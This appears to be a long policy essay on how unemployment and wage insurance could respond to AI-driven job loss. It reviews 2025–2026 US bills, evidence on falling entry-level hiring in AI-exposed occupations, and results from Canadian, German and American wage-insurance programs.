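The bill would tie these rules to a tax credit because the federal government can't simply order states to adopt them. Employers owe a federal unemployment tax of 6 percent on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $420, but get a $378 credit if their state's program meets federal conditions. If a state refused the new standards, its employers could owe $378 more per worker every year.

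The bill builds on an earlier one, which Senator Bennet's office outlines in its *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). The 2025 version would have set the jobseeker's allowance at $250 a week for 26 weeks and opened it to self-employed people and new entrants to the labor market. It would also have covered more gig workers under regular UI through the "ABC test," which treats someone as an employee unless they control their own work, do something outside the company's usual business and have an independent trade. Every state would have had to run a work-sharing program.

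Under the 2025 bill, the federal government would have paid for 13 extra weeks of benefits once the three-month average unemployment rate reached 5.5 percent, in the state or nationally. It would also have paid for them if the national rate rose half a point above its low for the past year, so benefits could lengthen early in a recession. The extension would have grown to 26 weeks at 6.5 percent unemployment, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. With the longest extension and the standard 26 weeks, someone could have drawn benefits for a year and a half. The 2026 bill also revises the triggers and adds weeks when unemployment is high. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks at 8.5 percent.

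Replacing 75 percent of pay would roughly double the typical rate, which might weaken the incentive to find work (moral hazard). Equitable Growth cites research on California from 2000 to 2020 that found UI had little effect on people's willingness to work, and studies in which better benefits helped people find more suitable jobs. But that evidence comes from benefits at about their present level. If much higher payments led people to search for longer, their chances of finding work could fall as they stayed unemployed (duration dependence), which could cancel out part of the gain from waiting for a better offer.

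The bill's Transition Wages program would support workers displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of payments, and also cites a Roll Call article that describes up to two years of income support and a tuition pilot. If eligibility depends on why the job disappeared, officials will face the same problem as the TAA investigators. The program could instead offer the same support to anyone whose occupation had few openings, which officials can measure, regardless of why they lost their job. Retraining would still be the riskier part of the plan. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* contrasts UI, which is in theory a simple cash payment, with training, which takes many forms, and advises against a single large bet on any one form.

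### What better unemployment insurance would still leave out

The bill would do much more for people on ordinary wages than for professionals. In a state where the average wage is $1,500 a week, the cap would be at least $1,000. Someone who had earned $1,200 would get $900, or 75 percent. A financial analyst who had earned $3,000 could get as little as $1,000, a third of the old wage and slightly more than the 28 percent that a well-paid Danish engineer eventually receives.

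Suppose the analyst takes 20 weeks to find a new job, which pays $2,200 a week. The analyst loses $60,000 in wages during the search, and UI replaces $20,000 of that. Over the next five years, the analyst loses another $208,000 to the lower wage, and UI replaces none of it. That second loss is a good argument for adding wage insurance, but not for limiting it to people displaced by AI.

Triggers can also miss job losses concentrated in a few occupations. Suppose claims handlers and bookkeepers make up 4 percent of a state's workforce, a quarter of them lose their jobs over two years, and half of those are still looking. That would raise a state unemployment rate of 4 percent to only 4.5 percent, a point below the 5.5 percent trigger, even though one in eight people in those occupations would be out of work. Lower triggers would help, but they would also extend benefits in places where other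 workers can find jobs easily.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argues that a separate scheme is needed because AI could make whole industries obsolete, so people could not just wait for hiring to pick up. Its "AI Displacement Insurance" would cover freelancers as well as employees, and pay more to people who were less likely to find work or needed more retraining. Companies that used AI heavily would contribute more. Each of these features could be part of ordinary UI. For example, a government can tax AI use without requiring laid-off workers to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI.

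The political argument for a separate scheme is harder to dismiss. Almost 80 percent of Americans in an October 2026 poll said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important, and few people feel that strongly about the rules for calculating unemployment benefits. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for displaced workers and job training, paid for by the technology industry. The *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), published by his office, includes endorsements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* reports that Congress has focused more on improper payments, especially fraud in the pandemic programs, than on better benefits.

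TAA suggests that this kind of support may not last. Congress renewed the program in 2002, 2011 and 2015 partly to win votes for trade agreements. The president's fast-track authority to negotiate trade agreements expired in 2021, and TAA stopped admitting workers a year later, when there was no trade deal for it to help pass. Wyden is using concern about AI to promote permanent changes to UI, which would avoid that weakness if they became law. But Blake thought the bill was unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

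### Making firms report AI-related job cuts

Some members of Congress want better information before they design any benefit. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had dismissed, how many jobs they had left unfilled and how many workers they were retraining because of AI. The department would publish the results.

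Since March 2025, New York's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed. Months later, none of the hundreds of employers that had filed notices had ticked it. AI may not have displaced anyone at those firms, but employers also had little to gain from admitting it if it had.

The federal bill covers unfilled jobs, which a layoff form misses, but it still depends on employers' own explanations. Those explanations could help economists spot trends, but they would become much less reliable if they determined who received benefits or which companies paid more tax. Statisticians could avoid asking about motives by combining surveys of which firms use AI with payroll records, then checking whether employment falls faster at those firms than at similar firms that don't use it. That would show roughly how many jobs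 AI was eliminating, and in which occupations, but not whether AI was the reason a particular claims handler lost their job.

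## What AI has done to cognitive jobs so far

Economists have begun comparing employment in occupations that AI could change a lot with employment in occupations it barely affects. So far they have found few extra layoffs, but a clear fall in the number of young people starting work in the occupations most exposed to AI. Wage insurance and short-time work are poorly suited to this pattern, because governments designed them for people with established jobs.

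### The labor market at the end of 2026

The American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected it to gain more than 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the latest fall in unemployment to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration probably explain much of that decline, so it isn't evidence of hidden job loss from AI. Still, people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so a low unemployment rate is weak evidence that the job market is healthy.

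Layoffs are low too. American employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. More than half of the drop came from government, which had announced unusually large cuts the year before. Technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than in 2025, and insurers announced more in November than in any earlier month on record.

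Employers blamed AI for 28 percent of November's job cuts. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that consumer-product makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that employers have attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the year to date, or 21 percent of the total. Employers have reasons to blame AI whether or not it was the cause, and some of these cuts are planned for years ahead. Even taken at face value, the year's AI-attributed cuts amount to fewer than one job for every thousand people in the labor force.

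### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, based on ratings of their tasks. A task gets one point if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, half a point if the model would need extra software, and zero otherwise. Software developers and customer service staff score high, and truck drivers and nursing assistants score low.

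Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Relative to the less exposed occupations, employment in the exposed ones fell by 19 percent, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, so total employment at that age fell by only 2 percent, although it grew in every older group.

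Employers have hired fewer young people into exposed jobs since 2022, while those already in such jobs have become less likely to leave them, by at least as much as young people in other jobs, so dismissals don't explain the gap. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially among older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge people learn from textbooks than knowledge they pick up on the job, which would explain why juniors are losing out and their managers aren't.

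The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and one of their checks weakens the evidence that it is. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, from November 2022 to June 2026, in a sample of firms going back to 2018. The last column compares occupations with similar shares of college graduates.

| Age | Gap in percentage points | Gap after allowing for education |
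|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations for the youngest group and leaves it only marginally significant. Something other than AI may have reduced graduate jobs, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. But if AI mostly replaces what people learn in college, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Other reasons for caution are that the two sets of occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. However, the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes higher rates a less likely explanation.

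Government records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Census Bureau economist Tucker found from employers' reports that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is a share of a smaller workforce. A firm that goes from hiring 30 juniors a year with a staff of 100 to hiring 24 with a staff of 80 has the same hiring rate but fewer openings.

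### Where the studies conflict

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen no faster among workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs than among workers whose jobs AI doesn't touch. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and ranked occupations by how much of the work people were giving to Anthropic's Claude models. Their method would have picked up a difference of about 1 percentage point.

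This is consistent with the payroll data, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and so doesn't assign an occupation to graduates who have never worked. When Massenkoff and McCrory counted job starts instead, they found that people aged 22 to 25 were 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though the result is barely statistically significant. They found no such fall among older workers. The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* traces the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labor force, which is how most students start.

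Recent graduates have had a hard time, with unemployment of 5.6 percent in early 2026 according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that their unemployment was not significantly higher in the summer of 2026 than in earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking added almost 2 percentage points to the rate and did not change the result. Many graduates who can't get into an occupation exposed to AI probably take other work. A marketing graduate who manages a café, for example, counts as employed, and in the payroll data would be part of the growth in less exposed jobs.

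The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is responsible. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, linked to official records of pay and hours. It compares people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with similar ones that hadn't. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the study rules out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Young people's employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, as in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't.

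Danish records don't show the fall in entry-level jobs that would be expected if firms were simply buying chatbots and no longer hiring juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that comparing adopters with non-adopters has its own problems. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may still leave junior posts empty because it expects to need fewer people next year, or cut hiring because it has lost customers to a rival with AI. The records also end in December 2024, when firms were using chatbots to draft text and answer questions but few had agents that could carry out long tasks. I would treat the Danish result as good evidence about chatbots but weak evidence about later tools.

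Some American evidence points the other way. The payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs found that firms spending heavily on AI increased their headcount, including early-career staff, by 10 to 12 percent more than similar firms that adopted it more slowly. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports an objection from two Harvard researchers that growing firms may simply spend more on everything, including AI.

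### People who already have exposed jobs

For workers with established jobs, the evidence is mostly reassuring. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) looked for layoffs using the previous occupations that people report when they claim unemployment benefits. The quarter of occupations most exposed to AI accounted for 27.8 percent of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3 percent in 2023–25, and through May 2026 they found no statistically significant rise for the state as a whole.

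The exceptions were graduates in highly exposed occupations, whose unemployment claims rose after ChatGPT's release and were still high in May 2026, and exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose claims were also high then. Technology firms were also laying off people they had hired during the pandemic, so AI may not explain all of these claims. Wage insurance is meant for these workers. If layoffs are starting to spread, claims data like these will show it before the national unemployment rate does. The data cover few new graduates, because they usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

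Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor, Despite AI*, linked a Census Bureau survey of which firms use AI to W-2 forms, the tax records of each worker's pay. At firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, the most exposed workers' pay grew 2 to 3 percent faster than their colleagues' pay, and they were no more likely to be laid off. But at firms that were cutting staff, exposed workers did roughly 6 to 7 percent worse than their colleagues. The study covers mainly older kinds of AI, and Chequer and colleagues warn that the survey may miss much of the effect of modern language models. The results do not conflict much with the payroll findings, because the study follows people who had already been hired.

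Workers who lose jobs exposed to AI may have a harder time finding new ones. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI than for others. If each layoff leads to a longer search, even a small number of layoffs can do a lot of damage.

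### No old wage to insure

If a bank stops recruiting junior analysts, a graduate who would have started on $65,000 might take a job as a receptionist on $38,000 instead. Wage insurance would cover none of the $27,000 annual difference, because the graduate's old wage is zero or whatever a summer job paid. Short-time work wouldn't help either, because the graduate has no hours to cut. It could even make things worse, since a bank that keeps its analysts on reduced hours needs fewer new ones. Tax credits for retaining staff have the same drawback.

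The government could insure graduates against earning less than the typical starting salary in their field. But many economics graduates never wanted to be analysts, and some of them would receive a subsidy for a job they had always meant to take. Students would also have a reason to choose degrees with a high insured salary, even if employers had stopped hiring people with those degrees. A flat payment avoids these problems. The nearest examples are Denmark's benefit for new graduates and the jobseeker's allowance in the Wyden bill.

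Anthropic proposes monthly payments for entrants to the job market who have searched for some time without success, with larger payments for those who take jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care, child care or infrastructure construction. The payments would not start until unemployment reached about 10 percent. On present evidence that is too late, because hiring of young people fell while unemployment was under 5 percent. Payments for people without jobs would also do nothing for the receptionist, whose situation may be more common than theirs.

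A program for entrants would therefore have to track hiring. Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that follows AI's effects on the economy, argues that hiring and labor force participation are better signals than unemployment, because many of those affected will never enter the workforce or will drop out of it. If help started only once enough people were drawing benefits, graduates who weren't entitled to any would not be counted.

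### How fast this could change

Much of what AI can do has not reached the workplace. Massenkoff and McCrory found that a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but they saw substantial use of Claude at work for 33 percent. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more than those with no exposure, and 17.4 percent had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. If displacement catches up with capability, many of the people who lose their jobs will have earnings far above the caps on existing benefits.

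Measures of how fast firms are adopting AI vary widely, depending on what counts as adoption, which can range from paying for a few chatbot accounts to reorganizing a claims department. MIT researchers found that the share of S&P 500 companies using AI rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025. The California researchers cite a figure of over 50 percent for businesses generally by February 2026. In Denmark, most employers in the exposed occupations had some kind of chatbot initiative by late 2024.

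AI agents, which can carry out multi-step jobs by themselves, are spreading faster among enthusiasts than in ordinary organizations. OpenAI estimates that the share of individual users who had handed over at least one task that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2 to 26 percent in six months. Within OpenAI, 98 percent of employees had used its coding agent in the past month, compared with 17 percent of users in other organizations and 1 percent of individual users. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and help from the developers, so their rate of use probably overstates how quickly other firms will adopt the agent.

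Contractors used the agent most, probably in part because clients already give them self-contained tasks with clear instructions, which are also the easiest tasks to give to an agent. A freelance translator or web designer whose clients did this would lose work without being dismissed, and usually has no unemployment insurance. Early-career workers used the agent least. Delegating well seems to take experience, and an experienced analyst who can delegate to an agent may no longer need a junior.

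Large employers' plans for job cuts span years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Normal departures could cover much of a cut that slow, and the people who lose out would again be those who were never hired.

### A passing wave or a lasting fall in demand

Economists disagree about whether AI will displace workers temporarily, as earlier technologies did, or permanently reduce the demand for cognitive work. The question matters for these schemes because most of them assume that displaced workers will have another job to go to.

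People who expect job losses from AI to be temporary can point to the poor record of past predictions. A well-known study classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, and a decade later employment in most of those jobs had grown solidly. The Danish survey shows how work adjusts. About 85 percent of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent had taken on entirely new ones, such as checking what the AI produced. Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace a little over 9 percent of American workers over ten years, or about 1.5 million people a year. That is roughly ten times the number of job cuts that employers have blamed on AI in 2026, but a healthy labor market could absorb it.

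In a model by Chequer and colleagues, demand for workers lasts because AI learns from data that workers generate on the job, so a firm that got rid of them would lose what keeps its AI useful. They simulated 20 years in which the cost of adopting AI fell 90 percent and the exposure of jobs to AI rose ninefold. Workers retrained, and long-run unemployment stayed under 6.5 percent. The premise that AI depends on workers' data is weak, because AI companies now train models extensively by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programs and mathematical proofs, and this takes far less data from workers. Another weakness is that the model's estimate of how well AI and people complement each other comes from firms that adopted AI before or around the release of ChatGPT.

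The argument for a lasting fall in employment is that AI may be able to learn a new office job as quickly as a displaced worker can. Earlier machines could not do the jobs that displaced workers moved to, so farm workers displaced by tractors could go to factories, and factory workers displaced by robots could go to offices. If AI can learn the new jobs too, retraining would help for a few years at most. The remaining jobs would be manual or personal ones, where a crowd of new applicants would push down pay. Anthropic's framework accepts that under these conditions there might be no realistic mix of retraining and job matching that restores full employment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

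Unemployment figures do not yet support a forecast of that size, though the period it covers has several years left. At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In 2026 he nonetheless joined nearly 200 economists and technology leaders in a public statement on AI's economic risks and opportunities that warned of job displacement.

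A passing wave of job losses and a lasting fall in demand for workers could both squeeze beginners while causing little unemployment, so the present data can't decide between them. Outcomes for experienced workers would help tell them apart. In a passing wave, people who lost jobs exposed to AI would keep finding other jobs at about the usual rate, and the losses would stay concentrated among the young. A lasting fall in demand should also reach older workers, lowering both their pay and their chances of being hired. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison using firms present in the data since 2021, the gap for people aged 26 to 30 was 7 points and statistically significant, but it almost disappeared once they controlled for education.

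## Does wage insurance work outside the American trade program?

The best evidence for wage insurance comes from RTAA, the American program for workers displaced by trade. People just old enough to qualify went back to work about three months sooner than people just too young. Canada and Germany have also tried topping up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job, with much weaker results. The difference may be due to badly chosen rules, which a new scheme could avoid, or RTAA may have done better than wage insurance usually would.

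### Canada's randomized trial

The Earnings Supplement Project ran in the mid-1990s in Winnipeg, Saskatoon, Toronto, Oshawa and Granby. It enrolled 8,144 people who had permanently lost a job after at least three years of continuous work. Half, chosen at random, were offered an earnings supplement, and the other half had only ordinary unemployment benefits. Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues (2001) published the evaluation in *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers*. Voyer (2010), president of the organization that ran the trial, summarized the results in *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*.

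The supplement covered 75 percent of the gap between old and new earnings, up to 250 Canadian dollars a week. The new job had to be for at least 30 hours a week and start within 26 weeks of the supplement offer. Payments ended two years after that offer, so someone who searched for five months could collect for 19 months.

Six in ten people offered the supplement did not find a job in time to qualify. Three in ten found a full-time job that paid less than their old one, and most of them claimed the supplement, so about two in ten received any money. Recipients collected an average of $8,705, and 44 percent were still drawing the supplement when it ran out.

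The offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the draw, those with the offer were earning 4.6 percent less than those without it, and they had collected unemployment benefits for almost exactly as long. The government spent $1,340 per person offered the supplement, while those people were only $569 better off on average. On these figures, more than half the money replaced earnings they would have had without the supplement.

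In focus groups held during the search period, workers said the offer had led them to consider entry-level jobs, in their own field or another, but had not made them search harder or earlier. Greenwood (2000) describes the effect on displaced workers as small and short-lived, and reports that a version for people who repeatedly claimed unemployment insurance had no effect on whether they worked.

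### Germany's scheme for workers over 50

Germany's Entgeltsicherung ("wage protection") was open from 2003 to 2011 to unemployed people aged 50 and over. In its later form, it paid half of the drop in take-home pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Someone whose monthly pay before tax fell from €4,000 to €3,500 lost €223 a month in take-home pay and received about €111 of it back in the first year. The new job had to pay the rate in the collective agreement or, where there was none, the customary local wage. People had to apply before they started the job and have at least 120 days of unemployment benefits left.

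Anyone who met the conditions had a legal right to the money, yet fewer than 12,000 people a year joined until 2009. Brussig, Bernhard and colleagues (2006), in *Zielstellung, Förderstrukturen und Effekte der „Entgeltsicherung“*, attributed the low take-up mainly to people not knowing about the scheme. Caseworkers rarely promoted it, and the rules were unclear. An early evaluation found no effect on older workers' chances of finding a job.

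Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016), in *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, tested that explanation. Around October 1, 2011, they mailed a brochure about the scheme to 2,600 randomly chosen unemployed men aged 50 to 64 who were entitled to it. They followed these men and about 20,000 similar men in official records until the end of 2012. The table shows the brochure's effect in percentage points.

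| Age | Knew about the scheme | Joined it by end of 2011 | Found a job by end of 2011 | Found a job by end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | +21 | +2 | −5 | +1 |
| 55–59 | +19 | +3 | +2 | +4 |
| 60–64 | +18 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

More men aged 50 to 54 joined the scheme but no more of them found work, so the extra payments were a windfall. These men also earned about €1,600 less over the 15 months than they would have otherwise, which van den Berg and colleagues attribute partly to their being choosier about jobs. Men aged 55 to 59 did find more jobs. But the scheme closed to new entrants at the end of 2011 and the gain was statistically significant only a year later, so some of the additional jobs can't have been subsidized. The result also weakened when the researchers allowed more fully for differences in local labor markets and types of layoff.

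The experiment mainly measured the effect of a brochure about wage insurance, not of the insurance itself. About two thirds of the men who did not receive the brochure already knew about the scheme, and those who learned of it had three months to find a job and apply. Still, the results are evidence against ignorance being the main reason so few men joined. Among men in their fifties who received the brochure, more than four in five knew about the scheme, but only 5 to 7 percent joined. Most of the rest did not find a job in time.

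### How much the rules explain

Hyman and colleagues suggest that the foreign schemes did worse because Canada required workers to find a job within 26 weeks and Germany required them to apply before starting work. RTAA had neither rule. Over 30 percent of the RTAA-eligible workers who found new jobs (over 40 percent in a revised version of the study) took longer than 26 weeks, so they would have received nothing under Canada's rules.

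| | Canada | Germany (final rules) | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the lost pay covered | 75 percent | 50 percent, then 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Age limit | None | 50 and over | 50 and over |
| Time limit on finding a job | 26 weeks from the offer | While 120 days of benefits remain | None, but payments shrink after ordinary benefits end |
| Who received payments | About 20 percent of those offered them | 1 to 7 percent of men in the experiment, depending on age and brochure | At most 25 percent of 50-year-olds using any TAA service |
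| Effect on employment | +4.4 points in full-time work within six months | None found at first, mixed in 2011 | +8 to 17 points over two years |

The deadline explains why so few Canadians were paid, but it does not explain the small effect on employment well. Under RTAA, people's chances of returning to work clearly rose only after a single quarter without a job, which falls within the Canadian time limit. A deadline should also encourage people to return to work sooner. With about 4,000 people in each group, the trial would almost certainly have detected an effect of 8 to 17 percentage points in the first six months.

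A likelier explanation is that workers eligible for RTAA would otherwise have taken longer to find a job. Those just too young for it took almost a year and a half. The Canadian trial enrolled people of all ages, many of whom would have found work soon anyway. Another Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project, supports this explanation. It offered single parents on long-term welfare half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark if they found full-time work within a year. Hyman and colleagues consider its effects very similar to RTAA's, despite that deadline. People on long-term welfare, like older workers from closed factories, were unlikely to return to work soon without help.

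The RTAA estimate may also be too high. The Canadian researchers assigned the offer at random, while about half of the RTAA estimate depends on a comparison with workers whose petitions the government had denied. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the program in Virginia, compared broader age groups and found small effects. That method probably understates the gain, because people find work less easily as they get older. I still expect a new scheme for displaced workers of all ages to have effects between the Canadian and American results, and closer to the Canadian one for people who find work quickly.

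### What cash bonuses achieved

In the 1980s several American states tried a simpler reward for returning to work quickly. In Illinois in 1984, officials offered randomly chosen claimants $500 if they found a job within 11 weeks and kept it for four months. On average, people with the offer drew unemployment benefits for about a week less than the others and earned about as much in their new jobs. Only about one in seven collected the bonus, so the program cost very little. Later trials in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington state had smaller effects, and van den Berg and colleagues note that only one of the bonus designs was cost-effective.

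A worker who gets a bonus keeps all the extra pay from a better-paid job. If the old job paid more than $42,000, taking a job at $42,000 instead of $40,000 leaves the worker $2,000 better off with a bonus, $1,000 under RTAA and $500 under the Canadian supplement. So a bonus gives people a reason to find work sooner without making them care less about pay.

The Illinois offer worked much better for people who could draw benefits for longer, and RTAA workers had unusually long benefits. In Hyman and colleagues' model, those benefits account for at most 7 percent of RTAA's effect, but the Illinois result suggests that the true share could be higher.

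Both kinds of payment can attract people who would otherwise never have claimed. A software tester who moves straight from one job to another costs the government nothing, but given the chance of a bonus, might file for benefits and start the new job two weeks later. Voyer describes a trade-off in when to offer wage insurance. Offering it at the start of a claim means paying many people for doing what they would have done anyway, while waiting to see who needs help means that some will by then have worse offers or none. Requiring several years in the old job, as Canada did, limits the first problem without delaying the offer.

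### Do people take worse jobs, or easier ones?

Besides settling for poor jobs, people with wage insurance might choose easier work at lower pay while the government makes up part of the difference. For instance, a regional sales manager might take a less demanding job as a sales representative, with the government covering half the drop in pay.

There is little sign of either in RTAA. Eligible workers found jobs that paid about the same as those of ineligible workers, and both groups had about 1.9 employers each over the four years. If eligible workers had taken poor jobs for the subsidy and left when it ended, they should have had more employers. In the last full quarter for which Hyman and colleagues had pay data, eligible workers earned $333 more than ineligible ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

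The evidence on pay growth is imprecise. Pay grew by about 3 percent among workers just too young to qualify, and the estimate for eligible workers was almost the same, but the margin of error runs from a slight fall in pay to growth of about 6 percent. The subsidy could easily have left people in jobs with no prospects without this showing in the data.

The records show quarterly earnings and the employer's industry, but not hours, occupation or job duties. Someone who kept up their earnings by working 50 hours a week instead of 40 would appear to have lost nothing. A manager who became a sales representative at a similar firm would appear only as someone earning less. The records also omit health insurance and pensions, which are a large part of many Americans' compensation. The average may also hide opposite effects. Some people could have found better jobs because they returned to work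 sooner, while others who would have returned quickly anyway took less than they could have got.

The Canadian results are more worrying because people offered the supplement were earning less after 15 months, even though more of them had found full-time work early on. Voyer thinks the supplement may have led a few to take lower-paying jobs than they would have otherwise. That fits the focus groups and the 75 percent subsidy, which leaves the worker with a quarter of any raise. Germany's scheme left workers with half of each extra euro in the first year and 70 percent in the second. Voyer suggests a payment that falls over time to give people a growing incentive to look for a better job.

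Good rules can prevent people from using the subsidy to work less. German officials adjusted the old wage for hours, so if someone went from 40 hours a week to 30, their new pay was compared with three quarters of their old pay. RTAA paid part-time workers only if they were also in approved training. Rules can't easily detect when someone takes a less demanding full-time job, so the best protection in that case is to have the worker bear a good share of the lost pay.

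### Could employers pay less?

Under a national scheme, employers could offer lower wages and let the state make up part of the difference. If a firm cut its offer to a former $80,000 analyst from $60,000 to $56,000, the analyst would lose $2,000 and the government would pay the other $2,000. Competition would stop the firm, because a rival could offer $58,000 and still pay less than the original $60,000.

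We can't tell from RTAA how often this would happen, because the program was tiny and employers usually didn't know who was in it. Workers sent their pay stubs to a state agency, which paid the subsidy into their bank accounts.

Research on tax credits for low-paid workers suggests that wage subsidies can push wages down. In the economist Jesse Rothstein's simulation of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings in the United States, each dollar spent raised workers' after-tax incomes by only 73 cents. The credit drew more people into work, which lowered wages even for people who didn't get it. Andrew Leigh found that where the credit became 10 percent more generous, wages fell by about 5 percent for high school dropouts but not at all for college graduates, few of whom receive it. Ghazala Azmat found that when British employers paid a similar credit through the pay packet,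 they took back part of it by paying claimants less than similar colleagues.

These findings suggest that employers could gain in two ways. They could single out subsidized workers and offer them less, or wages could fall because a large share of applicants will accept less. Paying workers directly, as RTAA did, makes it harder to single out subsidized workers, as do laws in many American states that stop employers from asking about past pay. Neither prevents the wider fall in wages. That fall is unlikely if insured workers are scattered among many employers and occupations, but much more likely if thousands of insurance claims handlers lose their jobs in one city and apply for the same office work.

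Germany's requirement that the job pay the collective or customary wage gave the government a defense, but researchers there found that people had difficulty getting approval for jobs without a collective agreement, according to Hyman and colleagues. Most American offices have no such agreement, so a similar rule would need a published wage for each occupation and area, and officials would have to decide which occupation a new job belonged to.

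Bonuses give professionals and their employers another way to game wage insurance. RTAA counted regular pay but not bonuses or overtime, which made it harder to inflate the old wage just before a layoff. Under the same rule, a bank could hire a displaced analyst on a low salary with a large annual bonus, and the government would cover half of a wage loss that was partly fictitious. A scheme for professionals would have to count all pay over the year and correct the payments afterwards, much as the tax system does.

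### Younger professionals

RTAA worked about equally well for people with and without degrees, which is encouraging, but the estimate of its effect applies to people close to 50. For a 30-year-old, the next job affects more years of earnings and often determines what work comes after it.

Young workers in particular raise their pay by changing jobs. Robert Topel and Michael Ward found that moves between employers accounted for about a third of the wage growth of young American men in their first ten years of work. A poor start can delay these gains. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that Canadian graduates who entered the labor market in a recession initially earned about 9 percent less than those who graduated in better times. They took about ten years to catch up, mostly by moving gradually to better employers.

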